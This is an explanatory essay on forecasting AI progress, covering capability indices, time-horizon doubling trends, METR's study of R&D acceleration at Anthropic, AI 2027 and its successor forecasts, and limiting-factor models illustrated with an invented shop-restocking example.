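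Tests of whether AI can learn from experience are beginning to appear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests this with a complex board game, and reports that models struggle with it. Low scores alone don't show that learning from experience is a separate ability, because the game may simply be very hard. Evaluators would also need to check whether models with a higher ECI learn more from playing.

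Covering more professions doesn't necessarily cover more of these dimensions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, review three benchmarks of digital work other than programming: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect scores to rise with practical usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job. METR's judgment tasks add a kind of work that is rare in these benchmarks.

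Collecting the missing data would be expensive. To compare memory and embodiment, evaluators would have to test the same models, with suitable harnesses, on both long runs and robots. Many vision-language-action models have never been tested on programming, and many language models have never controlled a robot. The ECI's method can't link the two sets of scores unless enough models have both.

### What a common factor can still predict

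A general score can be useful even if nobody knows why abilities rise together. Suppose models with ECI scores of 140 and 155 get 20% and 60% on a new software benchmark. Fitting the formula to those two results gives a slope of about 0.12 and a difficulty of about 152. The formula then predicts that a model with an ECI of 162, which hasn't been tested on the benchmark, will score 78%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, uses the same approach to predict models' scores on particular benchmarks and to forecast future capabilities. The combined score also predicted METR's horizons better than a typical single benchmark did. Some predictions were far off, though, and the paper notes patterns in the errors. These patterns mean that the same models are repeatedly better or worse at some kinds of task than one would expect from their general score, whereas random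 errors would tend to cancel out over many benchmarks.

Such predictions are most reliable for new tests that resemble the old ones. This includes software benchmarks, because the ECI already covers several and developers continue to invest in programming. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite excelling in its own field, and that training for well-known benchmarks may give a model a high ECI without a matching rise in ability.

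A fair test of the common factor would check whether it predicts scores better than a model's release date alone. Evaluators could run twenty recent models on a new memory or robotics benchmark, fit one curve to ten of the models using their ECI and another using their release dates, and use each curve to predict the scores of the other ten. If the ECI predicted no better than the date, the result would be evidence only that newer models tend to be better. If the ECI predicted clearly better, the shop's owner would have a reason to check the general score before paying for a trial in her stockroom.

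## Forecasts from one trend and what they missed

If a general score can predict how a model will do on a new benchmark, a trend in such scores might also predict what future models will be able to do. A forecaster chooses a measure, fits a doubling time to past results and decides what level counts as a milestone. Each choice can move the predicted date by a year or more.

### From a trend to a date

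If the current horizon is h, the milestone is M and the doubling time is d, then

wait = d × log₂(M / h)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. The table shows when agents would reach three milestones if the horizon doubled every four months or every seven. The 80% row starts at 2.4 hours, one fifth of the 50% horizon, using Kwa and colleagues' ratio.

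| Milestone | Doublings | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% success | 3.8 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month of work, 80% success | 6.1 | February 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

Each doubling adds three months to the difference between the two forecasts, which reaches 11 months for a month of work and 22 months for a year of work. The forecasts also depend on the starting point, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, starting from 5.3 hours would delay every milestone by about five months, and starting from 66 hours would bring each one forward by about ten months.

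Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, a one-year horizon arrives after 22 months instead of 30, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. Past data can barely test the assumption that doubling times shrink, yet it has a large effect on forecasts of distant milestones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight and curved trends by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

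The measure also affects how fast progress appears to be. The essay *General capability* points out that the ECI appears to rise slowly in a straight line, while time horizons rise exponentially. If every extra hour of time horizon meant an equal gain in ability, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

The milestone is often the least certain part of a forecast from one trend. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers took METR's 2025 paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although little of the paper is about AGI. In *Where is my ten minute AGI*, Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails, most of which take less than an hour, if agents can do hour-long tasks. Some people may not use the agents they have, but Epoch AI thinks limits on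 what agents can do also matter.

### Two forecasts from 2025

Kwa and colleagues extended their seven-month doubling trend and expected a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. Benchmark horizons have since grown faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in February 2025, so the trend implied about 2 hours 45 minutes a year later. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, and the bottom of its interval is nearly twice the forecast. Kwa and colleagues did mention that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six models supported this.

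*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, was much bolder. The forecasting group includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The accompanying forecast of time horizons curves upwards. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started by tdo (2025), read the curve as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November.

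The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about nine, but it was not many months early. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but when horizons grow this fast, they can soon reach a level that was forecast much too early.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions with what happened across many measures. They estimated that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's predicted progress took about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. The estimate also depends on how they combine the predictions. In the original assessment, averaging individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75%.

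Predictions about useful work are harder to grade. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) says *AI 2027* correctly predicted that agents would do well in research and programming while their commercial use remained uneven. Browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users, and a trial of shopping through ChatGPT at Walmart had disappointing results. METR's 2025 forecast about real software work depended on benchmark results carrying over to that work, and faster growth on the benchmark doesn't show that they do.

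### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026 many forecasters changed their minds because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks studying internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

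The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimates that the rate rose 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 estimate includes three unreleased models that were not included in an earlier figure of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

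Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. The remaining evidence includes informal polls in which employees said the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gives these little weight because an individual's speedup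 is not the same as the company's.

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the acceleration ratio. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

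The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, by a different route. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, he points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. On his reading, Anthropic's models would gain roughly 21 points a year, and the jump would add about eight more in one year. The models would keep those eight points, but the jump shouldn't raise the forecast for the next year's growth. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR did not rely mainly on these scores, and that they are only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

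According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much came from AI. This could be true even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasting because growth that depends on rising spending slows when budgets stop rising as fast, while growth from AI's own contribution could speed up further as the models improve.

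### The AI Futures Project's latest forecast

Five days after METR's study, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It focuses on the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The forecasters all expect this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

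The group has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, explains that the December 2025 model gave later dates partly because it included limits such as electricity, data centres and chips. The milestones in the table differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the *AI 2027* scenario | End of 2027 |
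| December 2025 | AI that develops software almost autonomously | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo only) | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (all the forecasters) | Probably in 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's study that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's figure is 1.9, and counting only 80% of the increase above 1 also gives about 1.7. In August, even their fastest model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. They conclude that the model was too slow. A result this surprising should also make a forecaster somewhat more suspicious of the measurement, particularly when most of the evidence is hidden.

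Lifland and colleagues compare forecasts from several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. In the researchers' full model, the runs that match METR's estimate give a median of February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match an estimate of the speed-up in May.

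These dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Much of their data comes from Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate, so an error in that estimate would shift their dates together. *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the newsletter thezvi, accepts that a superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance at somewhat under 50%, and it is too early to check the forecast.

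### Predicting a horizon from the ECI

METR's tasks have become too easy to give precise horizons for the newest models, so some forecasters estimate horizons from the ECI. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five more ECI points double the 80% horizon:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(ECI gain / 5)

The ECI frontier is rising by 14 points a year, so the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or about every four months. If an AECI point corresponded to the same increase in the horizon, Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year would mean a doubling every two months.

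The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* used this kind of conversion for Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that the model was 2.86 doublings ahead of Opus 4.6, which implies a horizon of 87 hours, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. METR later gave an early version of Mythos a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is compatible with the post's estimate, but a lower bound of 16 hours isn't evidence that the horizon is 87.

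The rule comes from a period when newer models scored higher on both measures, so it may reflect little more than their release dates. It is also applied to horizons longer than anyone has measured reliably. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used the AECI to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's current published horizons can't confirm that estimate.

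### Naam's comparison with everyday work

Naam compares horizons predicted from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's records of everyday work. At 80% success, the internal horizons are 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He finds that the predictions are 33 and 41 times as long, or almost nine hours and about six hours. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high. He concludes that such charts misrepresent both what agents can do at work and how quickly they are improving.

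He adjusted OpenAI's figure to account for impossible tasks and faulty tools, which narrows the gap and works against his argument. He describes no such adjustment for Google, so some of the difference between 33 and 41 may come from his method.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes on tasks that can be completed. If 10% of tasks of every length are impossible, the agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon falls to 22 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about three hours. If 20% are impossible, its success rate can't exceed 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam says his conclusions don't change much under different assumptions about these failures, but the exact ratios could change considerably.

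The comparison is more robust at 50% success. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the ECI prediction for OpenAI's 50% horizon is about 44 hours. OpenAI's October figures for tasks that agents finished alone imply a horizon of a little over two hours, so the prediction is still about 20 times too long.

One reply is that METR's times come from people new to the project. Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the work well may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's task lengths refer to such people, the gaps could shrink from 33 and 41 times to about three and four. METR measured ratios of 5 to 18, which would put the gaps between about two and eight times.

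Naam credits the *AI 2027* team with saying that benchmark times could differ greatly from times at work. The forecast used METR's scale, so METR's benchmark is the fairest test of its curve, which was also too high there at the end of 2025. Comparing the curve with work at OpenAI also tests the assumption that an agent with a long benchmark horizon can do equally long jobs in a company.

A constant gap between agents' horizons on the benchmark and at work would also delay the trend without ending it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if each took four months, or 35 months if each took seven. Agents would reach any given horizon at work two or three years after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam accepts this arithmetic, so his case for a much longer delay depends on the gap getting wider.

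### Is the gap constant?

Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The following horizons are a rough check, made by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published shares of tasks that agents finished alone in March and October, with each group of tasks placed at its logarithmic midpoint.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
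| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The highest ECI among OpenAI's models rose from 158.6 in March to 167 in September. Under the five-point rule, that rise should have multiplied horizons by about 3.2. The gap therefore widened by a factor of about 1.2 at 50% success and 2.5 at 80%. This supports Naam's claim for the 80% horizon, but at 50%, the horizon for everyday work grew almost as much as predicted.

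The 80% figures are much less certain because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. Researchers may also have given agents harder or vaguer work as they came to trust them, which would hide progress. A fixed share of impossible tasks can't explain the difference, because it would shorten both months' horizons by the same proportion and leave their growth unchanged.

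If benchmark horizons double every four months but the gap doubles every year, horizons at work still grow exponentially, doubling every six months. If benchmark horizons keep growing while the 80% horizon at work stays at 15 minutes, something the benchmark doesn't measure is holding agents back.

### No long series for several dimensions

A forecast based on many dimensions needs comparable results for all of them over several years. No such data seems to exist, since the longest series cover few dimensions and the broader ones are too short.

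| Measure | What it covers | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Duration | 2019 to 2026, with changes of tasks |
| ECI | Many benchmarks, but not memory across sessions, embodiment or learning in groups | Models released since 2023 |
| Rabanser and colleagues' measures | Four aspects of reliability | Models released over about two years |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Duration, memory and bargaining, combined in one bank balance | About a year |
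| BEHAVIOR Challenge | Planning and movement in a simulator | Two yearly contests |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities | Two models |

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4 a total score of 27 and GPT-5, released 29 months later, a total of 57. A straight line through these totals reaches 100 around the beginning of 2029. But the scores for speed, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval did not rise at all, so if the same data is used to extend a separate line for each of the ten abilities, the total never reaches 100. A straight line also fits any two points perfectly, so two totals are not enough to tell whether the trend is linear.

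Evaluators could start a useful series of measurements by testing each new leading model on the same tasks for duration, memory, autonomy and physical work. They would have to keep old models available to rerun whenever a test changed.

### Forecasts with a limiting dimension

If a job needs several abilities and none can replace another, the last one to reach the required level sets the date:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

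Here T₁ is the date when the first ability becomes good enough, and so on. A single-trend forecast gives only one of these dates. For a shop that wants an agent to take over its restocking completely, a forecast might look like this, where every row starts in February 2026. All the numbers except the 12-hour horizon are invented.

| Requirement | Start | Needed | Pace | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
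| Length of job completed half the time | 12 hours | 167 hours | Doubles every 4 months | May 2027 |
| Old messages the agent fails to recall | 10% | 1% | Halves every 9 months | August 2028 |
| Deliveries it fails to unpack properly | 50% | 5% | Halves every 12 months | June 2029 |

The time-horizon trend alone puts the full takeover in May 2027, two years too early. Even if the time horizon doubled every two months, the full takeover would not happen any sooner. Hiring someone to unpack the deliveries would bring it forward by ten months, to August 2028, when memory becomes good enough.

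If each of three requirements has a 70% chance of being met by a given date, the chance that all three are met is 34% if they are independent and 70% if they are always met or missed together. The combined forecast therefore depends on whether the abilities improve together, as well as on the forecast for each one.

A forecast from a single trend can still give the right date if the trend happens to follow the ability that limits progress. AI research doesn't require robots to handle objects, so slow progress in robotics is no reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive late. METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power and data at Anthropic and saw none that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study and it is not confident. Judgment may also be a limit, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.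 The AI Futures Project includes research taste in its model, but taste is hard to measure well enough to know where its trend is going.

Cost can also limit what agents achieve. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates, with high uncertainty, that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, so people achieved more at larger budgets. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

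Forecasts based on a limiting dimension can also predict dates that are too late. A forecaster who extends the trend in one weak ability assumes that developers will keep improving it in the same way, but they may find a way around it. The shop's agent doesn't need to recall 99% of old messages unaided if its harness can check every order against the suppliers' latest emails. A forecaster should therefore ask what the job needs done, and then whether better tools, another agent or a person could do the part that holds the agent back.
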